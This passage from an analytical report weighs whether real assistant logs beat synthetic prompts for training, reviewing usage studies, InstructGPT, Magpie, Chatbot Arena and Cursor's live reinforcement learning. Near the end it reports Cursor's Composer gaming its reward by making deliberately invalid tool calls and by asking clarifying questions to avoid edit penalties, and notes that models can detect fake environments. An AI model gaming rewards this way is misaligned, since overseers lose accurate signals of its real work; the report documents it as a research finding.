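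But users do become more ambitious. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need to do the tasks that Codex users requested. The share of individual users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026. If people ask for more as models improve, users of the best model will send requests that users of weaker models haven't thought to try. A rival couldn't get those requests from its own users, however many it had. This would be one of the better reasons to want a leading lab's logs in particular, but the evidence is indirect because the study followed only one lab's product.

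### Length, turns and missing information

Real requests have become very long, and users don't type most of the text. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and requests about code routinely exceed 20,000.

Imitating such a request means imitating both the user's words and the material the agent adds. A model can easily write ten plausible words about a rounding error, but it has much more trouble inventing the project they refer to, with its years of earlier decisions and half-finished changes. Benchmark makers solve this by using real projects from GitHub. That works well for public code, but it doesn't help with a company's private spreadsheets or the email thread behind a request like "make this sound less annoyed".

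The number of turns depends heavily on the product. Anthropic compared chat and Cowork conversations with Claude Code sessions, looking at those that produced a blog post or article. The median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt, even though the underlying requests were similar. A lab that trained only on single prompts would therefore miss the longer conversations in which people also get articles written.

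Skill and stakes also affect how much people follow up. Claude's users took about 1.5 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from higher-paid occupations as in those from the lowest-paid group. The scientists in Liao and colleagues' study followed up on about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

Users often supply in later turns what their first prompt left out, as with the tax code in the invoice example. A single-prompt benchmark has no user to add the missing fact, so its makers have to state the task completely or accept several different solutions. A model trained on complete tasks gets little practice in noticing that something is missing, or in deciding whether to ask about it or make a sensible guess.

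None of the usage studies compares real prompts with model-written substitutes. The closest evidence is Anthropic's estimate of the years of education needed to understand each prompt and answer. On average, Claude's answers required about one year more than the prompts. The gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games and 1.7 for apps and websites. It almost disappeared for blog posts, emails and academic papers, possibly because users often paste in a draft. Anthropic suggests that part of the gap is stylistic, since prompts are often terse and informal while Claude replies in polished prose.

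Synthetic prompts that a model writes in its usual style will probably be too polished, especially when they describe something to build. This is only a partial test, because Claude was answering people rather than imitating them. A lab can tell a model to write carelessly, and the typing errors will probably look convincing.

Omissions in real prompts are harder to imitate than what the prompts include. A model writing a synthetic prompt about a rounding bug must leave out the cause it has just invented, while still including whatever a puzzled developer would have noticed. Doing this well requires examples of what real users leave out. Public collections of chats provide some, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that these skew towards casual use. A lab that relied on them could end up imitating casual chats well but professional requests,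 such as those from accountants, poorly.

### Whether an answer can be checked

Benchmark makers prefer questions whose answers a program can check. SWE-bench has regression tests, and a mathematics benchmark has a list of correct results. Most of what people ask ChatGPT and Claude for in conversation has neither. For example, a program can check whether a report has five sections, but not whether a manager could use it. Explanations, documents and guidance together make up 43% of Claude's outputs in chat and Cowork.

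Answers to work requests are often no easier to check. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decisions account for 21.6% of American work requests to ChatGPT and advice for 9.0%, compared with 6.7% for computer tasks. It may take months to learn whether a decision was good, and users are unlikely to go back and tell the assistant.

Users rarely judge the answers they get on political subjects. Only 19% of the Rutgers panel's political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answer. People asked for evidence in 0.22% of them, and when they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. A log of political questions would therefore give a lab plenty of prompts but few judgments, and those judgments would often reflect the user's politics. In coding sessions, by contrast, developers often correct the agent.

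This limits how useful the subject figures are for training. If a log showed that people want advice four times as often as code, a lab couldn't simply train four times as much on advice. It would first need a way to score the answers, which real prompts don't provide.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A model could score well on benchmarks and still disappoint the people who use it. None of the usage studies tests this directly, but Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users offers a hint. People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacks the judgment, awareness of context and grasp of a situation that their work requires.

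Those are the opinions of Claude users who chose to take part, not of typical workers. But the qualities they name are hard to test with a prepared question, because it has to contain all the context needed to answer it.

A lab that chose its training prompts by their effect on benchmark scores might therefore not notice that its model wasn't improving at such work. Grading with another model may not help, because a grader that prefers answers like its own could reward the faults the lab wants to remove.

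### What a mismatch costs

A small invented example can show how much a lab loses by practising on the wrong mix. Say people use an assistant for three types of task, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of requests. The lab can afford 10,000 training prompts, and the model's error on each type is 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts of that type. Going from 100 prompts to 400 halves the error, and halving it again takes 1,600. Users experience the average error, weighted by how often they bring each type:

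average error = 0.5/√n₁ + 0.3/√n₂ + 0.2/√n₃.

A lab guided by benchmarks might put 85% of its prompts into the second type, because those answers are easy to check, and only 10% and 5% into the other two. Its model would become very good at the second type, which makes up 30% of what people want. The table compares this with three other ways of dividing the same budget.

| Split between the three types | Average error with 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for an error of 0.0170 |
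|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-like: 10%, 85%, 5% | 0.0280 | 27,100 |
| Equal: a third each | 0.0173 | 10,400 |
| Same as use: 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.0170 | 10,000 |
| Best possible: 44%, 32%, 24% | 0.0169 | 9,900 |

At any scale, the lab with the benchmark-like split needs about 2.7 times as many prompts to match one whose split copies usage. This factor doesn't depend much on the assumption that error falls with the square root of n. If error fell with the fourth root, which means much slower learning, the factor would be 2.4.

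The best split gives rare types somewhat more than their share of use, because the first prompts of any type reduce the error most. One more prompt of a given type reduces the average error by about share/(2n^(3/2)), where share is that type's share of use and n is its number of prompts. At the best split, this reduction is equal for all three types, since otherwise the lab could gain by moving a prompt from one type to another. That makes n proportional to share to the power 2/3. This split needs only about 1% fewer prompts than copying usage exactly.

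A lab that knew only that the three types of task existed, and so used an equal split, would need just 4% more prompts than one with perfect usage figures, so knowing the exact shares helps little here. The shares are also partly public, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announced publicly downloadable data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

Whether a factor of 2.7 matters depends on the price of a prompt. If a model can write each one for a cent, the extra 17,100 prompts cost $171. If each needs an environment and costs $520 in total, as in the earlier invented example, they cost almost $9 million, and the lab would do better to change its mix of prompts.

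A missing type is far more damaging. The formula gives no value for zero prompts, so we can set the error there to 1, the same as with a single prompt. A lab with no prompts of the third type then has an average error of at least 0.2, however much it spends on the other two. That is almost twelve times the error of the lab that copies usage. In real models, practice on one kind of task often improves others, which would lower this error, but only training experiments can show by how much. Still, the example suggests that a log helps a rival most by revealing tasks it hadn't thought of.

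That use may not require many logs. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of any given type that makes up 0.1% of use. Once the lab recognises the type, it can write or commission more examples. Rare types are harder to cover when there are many of them. If a fifth of all use consisted of 10,000 equally rare types, the same sample would contain examples of fewer than 600 of them. A lab would need a very large log to find the rest, unless training on some of them also improved its model's handling of the others.

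## Experiments that compare training on real and on other prompts

Very few experiments train the same model twice and change only where the prompts come from. In most comparisons the answers change too, so either the prompts or the answers could explain a better score. Most also use small models and measure success by which of two answers a human or machine judge prefers.

### InstructGPT and academic tasks

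The oldest comparison is in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It compared prompts from OpenAI's customers with FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic datasets for tasks such as translation and classification, with an instruction added to each example. Around 2021, researchers were fine-tuning models on such datasets to teach them to follow instructions.

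The team fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about a million examples from each collection. InstructGPT also started from GPT-3, but the team trained it on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, then used human rankings and reinforcement learning. Most of its prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on their data. The team took at most 200 prompts from each user and tested the models on customers who had supplied no training data.

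Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over the FLAN model's 78% of the time and over the T0 model's 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues partly attribute this to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering are common in academic datasets because they are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

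The prompts weren't the only difference, though. Answers in academic datasets are often a label or a short phrase, whereas contractors wrote full replies for InstructGPT, and only InstructGPT went through reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' answers, because its training method was the same as T0's and FLAN's, although the answers still differed. T0 beat this version in 27% of comparisons, and FLAN did so in 30%. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems to understate the gap.

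OpenAI also couldn't start with logs, because customers rarely typed instructions to plain GPT-3. For the first version of its instruction-following model, contractors wrote the prompts, basing some of them on the uses that people had described when they applied for access. At that early stage, at least, contractors' prompts could substitute for users' prompts, since the resulting model was good enough for customers to start giving it instructions, which OpenAI could then collect.

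Later researchers could make a better comparison because models had become good enough to write the answers. Using one model to answer both sets of prompts removes the difference in answers that confounds the comparison with FLAN and T0. The alternatives to real prompts have also improved, since a synthetic prompt looks much more like a user's request than a translation exercise does.

### One teacher for both kinds of prompt

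Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, came closest to changing only the prompts. Their real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They removed toxic conversations and duplicates and kept only the first message of each conversation, which left 453,889 prompts. The synthetic prompts came from Magpie, which gives a chat model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, so the model writes the message itself.

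In each comparison, the same strong model, called the teacher, answered both the real and the synthetic prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned from the results. GPT-4 then graded the trained model from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. With the largest Llama 3.1 model as the teacher and 49,052 examples of each kind, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.20 after training on real prompts and 5.61 after training on synthetic ones. With Google's Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

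This is the best evidence that real prompts contain something useful that synthetic ones lack, but it has weaknesses. To match the size of the synthetic sets, the team kept only the real prompts with the highest-rated answers, which at 49,052 examples meant about one in nine. Magpie's examples were also filtered, but perhaps less strictly. The same group created LMSYS-Chat-1M and MT-Bench, so the test may happen to suit the data.

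The advantage was also much smaller against Magpie's best collection, which has 300,000 examples. Training on real prompts gave a score of 6.54, compared with 6.40 for synthetic ones, even though a larger version of Llama had answered the real prompts. For one of the four students, OLMo 2 13B, training on the Magpie collection gave a better overall score (6.85 against 6.49). Ma and colleagues point out that Magpie's collection contains conversations of several turns and theirs doesn't, and that the student trained on their data did better on the first turn.

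Synthetic prompts vary a lot in quality. *Magpie* (2024) compares its method with the older Self-Instruct, in which a model writes new prompts that imitate a few seed examples. The same small Llama model generated 100,000 examples by each method, and models trained on Magpie's examples did significantly better on every test. Self-Instruct's prompts mostly followed the patterns of their seeds. An experiment that compares real prompts with those from a poor synthetic method will therefore overstate the value of logs.

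Ma and colleagues also varied the answers while keeping the prompts the same. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes answers collected in mid-2023 from 25 models, some of them from the GPT and Claude families. A student trained on these stored answers scored only 4.15, even when Gemma had picked the best answer to each prompt that had several. A student trained on new answers from the largest Llama 3.1 scored 6.82. Replacing the answers therefore raised the score by 2.67 points, about four times the gain from replacing synthetic prompts with real ones. The choice between two modern teachers mattered less, since a student trained on Gemma's answers to the same prompts scored 6.40.

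In this experiment, using real prompts helped more than switching from one good teacher to another, but much less than replacing old answers with new ones. This weakens the case for selling old logs as ready-made training examples. A buyer would do better to keep the prompts and have a current model answer them again, which any lab can do with an open-weight model.

Two open post-training projects used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) removed WildChat from its fine-tuning data and found a small but noticeable drop on most skills. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to general instructions. Removing WildChat took away both the users' prompts and OpenAI's answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the prompts alone. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) keeps the same prompts and collects new answers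 from many models, which helps in choosing which model's answers to train on but can't measure the value of the prompts.

### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets, which is a better guide for a lab that has to pay for its data than comparing equal numbers of examples. The researchers priced a human example at $1.30, based on the cost of an earlier crowdsourcing project, and a synthetic example of a helpful conversation at about one cent. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a model judge compared the models' answers with reference answers.

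At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. But adding more synthetic data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars, while human data kept improving the models as the budget grew. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result for helpfulness, though none did for summarising. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples stopped adding new information because one small model wrote them all.

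They also tried mixtures, with about one to seven synthetic examples per human one. These almost always did worse than the better source alone. This is weak evidence against the common advice to add some human data to keep synthetic data varied, at least for small models and this simple way of mixing.

The study changes the prompts, answers and judgments together, so it can't show how much the prompts alone contributed. Its price is for a lab that has to hire people, whereas a lab with a popular assistant gets prompts as a by-product. The study is therefore more useful for judging what a rival without users should do. On a small budget, such a rival should generate synthetic data.

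### Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a closely watched ranking, and developers whose models take part can collect the prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tests how useful those prompts are to the developers.

The team, which included researchers at the AI company Cohere, fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, languages, mathematics and code. Each version received the same amount of training. The versions then answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested general knowledge with MMLU,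 a large multiple-choice exam.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate, and the first 30% brought most of the improvement. The gain appeared only on the test that resembled the added data, and general knowledge didn't improve. Differences in the answers may have contributed to the gain, because the experiment didn't hold them constant. The experiment also used only one training run per mixture, but a gain of 26 points is hard to dismiss as chance.

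LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes what this means for its ranking. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the result is about ArenaHard, a fixed test with a machine judge, and argues that it therefore doesn't show that Arena's human voters would prefer the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, which could improve its score from the machine judge more than its appeal to human voters.

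Some of the gain could also come from repetition. About a fifth of the 197,217 single-message prompts that Cohere received through Arena were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. People evidently try the same riddles on every new model, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". A lab can use last month's prompts to prepare for next month's test, but this helps less with a coding assistant whose users bring new problems.

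A lab that knows what Arena prompts look like may be able to get at least part of the gain from Arena data by training on synthetic data instead. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes an AI agent that trains other models, and tests it on ArenaHard with a 4-billion-parameter student model. Given instructions on preparing data, the agent produced synthetic rewriting and role-play tasks that matched ArenaHard's style and subjects, and the student scored substantially higher than one trained without those instructions.

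Arena data was unevenly distributed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. The paper's conference version gives shares of 20.4% and 19.2% for the two largest recipients, and 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

Some labs received more prompts because they tested more unreleased models on the site. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it entered three models instead of one. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the comparisons that the team sampled on their busiest days, while no model from Reka, a small developer, exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replies that every developer may submit models and that it shows the best ones more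 often to give visitors a better experience.

This inequality probably affects the ranking more than it affects the quality of the labs' products. Arena had collected about 3 million votes, a small number compared with the traffic of a popular assistant. The labs that received the most Arena data mostly had far more data from their own users.

### Real prompts from the wrong users

Logs also differ from one another, so real prompts may help only with users like those who wrote them. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this with 479,000 English prompts and answers from WildChat. Their method, LENS, divides the prompts by date, region or user group (how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it).

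Each comparison used two copies of a model trained on equal amounts of data. One copy learned from prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, and the other from prompts of a different kind, such as those from another region. GPT-4o then compared their answers. The experiment covered 192 combinations and three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the mismatched copy lost and won; most of the remaining comparisons were ties. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection score 0.96.

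| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The age of the prompts had a believable but modest effect. Excluding ties, the model trained on up-to-date prompts won about 54% of the time, and its advantage tended to grow as the other model's data got older. Later prompts were often longer and contained more instructions about format, which older data would have covered less well.

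The results for user groups and regions are much more surprising. The experiment tested every pair of groups and every pair of regions in both directions, and models trained on data from one group or region hardly ever won when tested on another. WildChat's answers came from various OpenAI models, so some groups may have received better answers than others, but that would not explain this pattern. If Californians had received better answers than Parisians, the model trained on Californian data should have won in Paris as well as in California.

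Near-copies in the training data may explain part of this. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but they don't report keeping each user's prompts entirely in either the training set or the test set. Heavy users often sent one template repeatedly with small changes, so the matched model may have been trained on requests almost identical to those in the test. Ouyang and colleagues had avoided this problem by testing on different customers. The degree of mismatch doesn't explain the results well, because prompts differed less between user groups than between dates, yet the losses were twice as high. Given this discrepancy, the results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

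LENS contains no synthetic prompts, so it can't show whether real ones are better. If its results hold, they favour a lab's own logs over another lab's. A Chinese lab that bought an American assistant's logs would be training on requests from people who may use assistants quite differently from its own customers. The logs would also lose value as they aged.

### Agent tasks

The sessions that resellers may be selling come largely from coding agents, for which there is the least evidence. Researchers have started to build tests from such sessions. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 sessions from the programming tools of their employer, JetBrains. In the third of these sessions that had at least three user messages, people asked for a much wider mix of work than benchmarks based on GitHub issues contain. They also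 asked questions about the code, planned, reviewed and ran things, and switched between these activities.

The team then rearranged 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, so that the agent received each one in several steps, as it might from a real user. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agent but didn't consistently change how many tasks it solved. The pilot involved no training, but it suggests that a large difference in the form of requests can leave an agent's success rate much the same, so some differences between logs and benchmarks may not reflect gaps in a model's skills.

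*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) turns 89 recorded sessions into tasks, with a model playing the user. Its selection rules show why logs are hard to convert into tasks. For the sessions it added from Baumann and colleagues' collection, it required at least three user messages and a public copy of the project as it stood at the start. It excluded sessions in which the agent had relied on something outside the project that might no longer be available, such as a GitHub issue. Much of the work people do inside companies would fail these conditions.

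The agent training projects that publish their methods mostly get their tasks from sources other than usage logs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a lab that starts with about 236,000 code changes from public projects and keeps 30,000 to 60,000 as tasks, after checking that the tests pass with the original fix and fail without it. *Tev* (2026) reviews the open training sets and finds that most tasks come from GitHub projects or are created by models, for instance by putting bugs into working code. It also lists two projects that rebuild environments from records of agents at work, an approach that might one day make logs much more useful to a buyer.

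Paid experts are another source of training prompts. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for the data company Surge AI. Each specification lists requirements that a grader can check one by one, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what must stay unchanged, which are all missing from a developer's message like "totals are off by a cent again".

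The claim that real prompts make better models is still untested for agents. None of these projects trains one agent on real requests and another on invented ones with equally good environments and graders. Training on users' reactions wouldn't test the claim either, because it changes how the agent is scored as well as the prompts.

### Style, reliability and new skills

Training on real prompts could make people like a model's answers more, reduce its mistakes on common requests, or teach it to do new things. The experiments give good support only for higher preference scores. Ma and colleagues' student models, the models trained on Arena data and the Tulu 3 model all did better on tests in which a judge rates answers to general requests. Such judges reward correct answers, but they also respond to tone, length and layout, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples.

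The evidence on reliability is weaker, because a preference score doesn't measure how often an answer would have failed the user. In tasks where it had to rely only on a text in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so this comparison can't show that customers' prompts were better for training than other prompts. A proper test would take common requests from a log, define success for each, and compare failure rates after training on real and synthetic prompts.

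The chat experiments give little evidence that models gained new skills. The MMLU scores of Cohere's model stayed flat or fell slightly. Ma and colleagues translated their real prompts into Japanese, had strong models answer them, and trained student models on the results. The students became much better at following Japanese instructions but still lacked knowledge specific to Japanese culture, because the translated prompts couldn't teach them much about Japan.

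A related experiment with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text, also found a small effect. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI (2025) varied the share of conversational text in a model's training data as part of its work on BeyondWeb, a method that rewrites web pages as training data. The model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens each time. Its average score on 14 tests of knowledge and reasoning was 43.2% with a 3.67% share of conversational text, 44.0% with a 20% share, and 44.1% with a 50% share.

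The conversational text came from transcripts, customer support pages, FAQs and forums, so the experiment tests the style of the data rather than assistant logs. The synthetic method had a much larger effect. In another experiment at the same scale, a model trained on a mix of web pages and BeyondWeb's rewritten text scored 4.2 points higher than one trained on the same amount of ordinary web text.

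These tests could easily miss the skills that matter most to buyers of logs. A few hundred thousand chat prompts are unlikely to teach a model much chemistry or history, so a flat MMLU score is unsurprising. A model can learn to find bugs in an unfamiliar project through practice and reinforcement learning, but the experiments that isolate real prompts use only supervised fine-tuning.

### From small models to frontier models

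InstructGPT is the only large model in these comparisons, and it dates from 2022. The others had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Within that range, size made no clear difference. In LENS, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost almost equally often when their prompts were out of date (44% and 45%). In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the synthetic collection did better only for the largest student, but that student also belonged to a different model family.

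The leading labs would probably benefit less. They already have large collections of real prompts, and in the Arena experiment the first 30% of such data helped much more than the next 40%. Their synthetic prompts also come from much stronger models than the 8-billion-parameter one that Banerjee and colleagues used. If Lambert is right that most of a leading model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, better prompts for supervised fine-tuning will also help less than they did in these experiments.

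But the experiments could also underestimate what today's logs are worth. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain conversations from 2023 and early 2024, when most people asked chatbots for a story, an explanation or a short piece of code. A current coding session can include a real project, a vague complaint and several rounds of corrections, which are much harder to imitate.

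## How live products turn logs into training, and where it fails

Recent coding sessions are hard to imitate but also hard to train on. A log records one attempt at a task, whereas reinforcement learning requires a task that a model can attempt repeatedly and a score for each attempt. A lab can rebuild the task from the log in its own data centre, or it can train on live use, where customers supply both the task and the score. The code editor company Cursor has published accounts of using both methods.

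### From a raw log to a training task

A lab that wants to rebuild the invoice session starts by removing personal data, such as customers' names and any passwords the agent found in a settings file. This can damage the task. If the lab replaces the invoice amounts with random ones, the totals may no longer be a cent out, and the bug disappears. The lab also removes duplicates so that one user's template doesn't dominate the training. Unless it counts the copies first, it loses track of how common each request is.

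Next, the lab groups the requests by task and decides how much of each type to use. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained the model behind its coding agent on a mix of tasks that reflects the most common uses, including many kinds of programming work that popular benchmarks leave out. Broad categories like these can hide rare tasks, and finding those tasks may be the best reason to look at logs.

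The lab then looks for requests that its current model sometimes fails, since the model learns little from tasks it always or never solves. This removes the easy requests and the hardest ones, which the lab may want back once the model has improved. With agent tasks, the lab can't measure the failure rate until it has built the environment, so it must guess from clues in the log, such as how often the user corrected the agent. Later in training, Cursor favoured tasks on which its model had taken more turns or reasoned at greater length.

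Building the environment takes much more work. Besides the files in the log, the lab needs the rest of the project, the right version of each library and perhaps a database. Cursor gives each practice task its own virtual machine and runs a second copy of its production servers so that the agent's tools work as they do for customers. Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the copy has to be close because models can sometimes detect a fake environment. The tasks that a lab manages to rebuild tend to come from self-contained projects, since outside services are hard to copy.

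If the task involves more than one message, the lab also has to simulate the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that assistant models, the obvious choice for this role, play users badly, and that better assistants do it worse. They then trained models to imitate users. With these more realistic simulated users, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. A lab that rebuilds the computer faithfully but simulates the user poorly may therefore overestimate its model.

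The task also needs a grader, because only what the grader can score affects training. A test can check that the invoice adds up, but the lab needs another check that the agent left the tax code alone, a requirement the developer mentioned only later. Short requests make grading harder. CursorBench, Cursor's internal test, takes its tasks from sessions by the company's own engineers. Its median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, yet its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. Many solutions could satisfy such a request, and a grader that accepted only the engineer's own would penalize other good solutions.

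After training, the lab tests the new model, releases it to some users and measures how they respond. Labs usually change several things between versions, so even a clear improvement may not show whether the logs helped.

Few logs reach this stage, even for chat, which requires no environment. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained mainly on about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected for signs that the user had reacted. Of those roughly 20,000 conversations, about 6,000 had no follow-up message, which left 14,000. A company with millions of users can discard this much and still have enough data, but a buyer who pays by the session may spend most of its money on conversations it discards.

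### Cursor's code completion

Live training avoids rebuilding the developer's environment, because the model works on the developer's own computer and the developer's reaction provides the score. Cursor first used it for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as the developer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. The training signal is whether the developer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

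A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

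The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model. Once Cursor has updated Tab, the old reactions no longer reflect the new version's behavior, so the company releases the new version and collects more. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming they typed as much, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Prompts alone couldn't have taught the model this, because it had to learn which suggestions developers ignore.

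The label is crude, though. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection when a developer considers a good suggestion for 11 seconds, and an approval when a developer accepts a bad one and then deletes it. Over hundreds of millions of requests a day, random errors largely cancel out, but consistent ones don't. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning and frequent updates for the Copilot model that suggests edits.

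### Cursor's coding agent

Judging an agent is harder, because it may read dozens of files before changing anything. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor extended live training to Composer, the model behind its agent. Software in the editor records what users do, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust the model, then tests the new version on CursorBench and other tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

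Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and Cursor doesn't report the starting values or how long the test ran. But they come from people doing their own work, so they are better evidence of usefulness than a model judge's preferences. The test doesn't show whether the same effort spent on rebuilt tasks would have achieved more.

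Cursor still trains Composer mainly on rebuilt tasks. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and then with reinforcement learning, and the score on CursorBench rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. When Cursor ran both models on two public benchmarks, the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of tasks. Moonshot had reported higher scores for Kimi (73.0% and 50.8%), and by its figures the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears. The gain was largest on Cursor's kind of work, as one would expect if matching the training mix to real use helps. But since Cursor designed both the training mix and CursorBench, an outsider can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to another company's users.

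During live training, Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began making such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing the code. The share of responses with edits was falling sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

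Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training but also harder to get away with, because users who want something done will notice. That is only partly reassuring, since Cursor caught the excess of clarifying questions through its own monitoring. The argument also depends on the reward reflecting what users want, which it failed to do in both cases.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it and that the two had worked together on Grok 4.6. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. A developer of general models now owns both the editor and the data on how its users react.

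### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users don't press Tab to accept an answer or keep it in a codebase, so their next message is often the best available sign of their reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as a correction or clarification, and only 1.25% contained praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, feedback of this kind made up 83% of messages.

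It is less clear how to learn from user feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took 20,000 conversations in which users seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers. They gave it only the original request for one set of answers and included the user's complaint for the other. They then trained two small models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores for WildChat conversations.

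| Model and test | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B on MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral 7B on MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna 7B on WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B on WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

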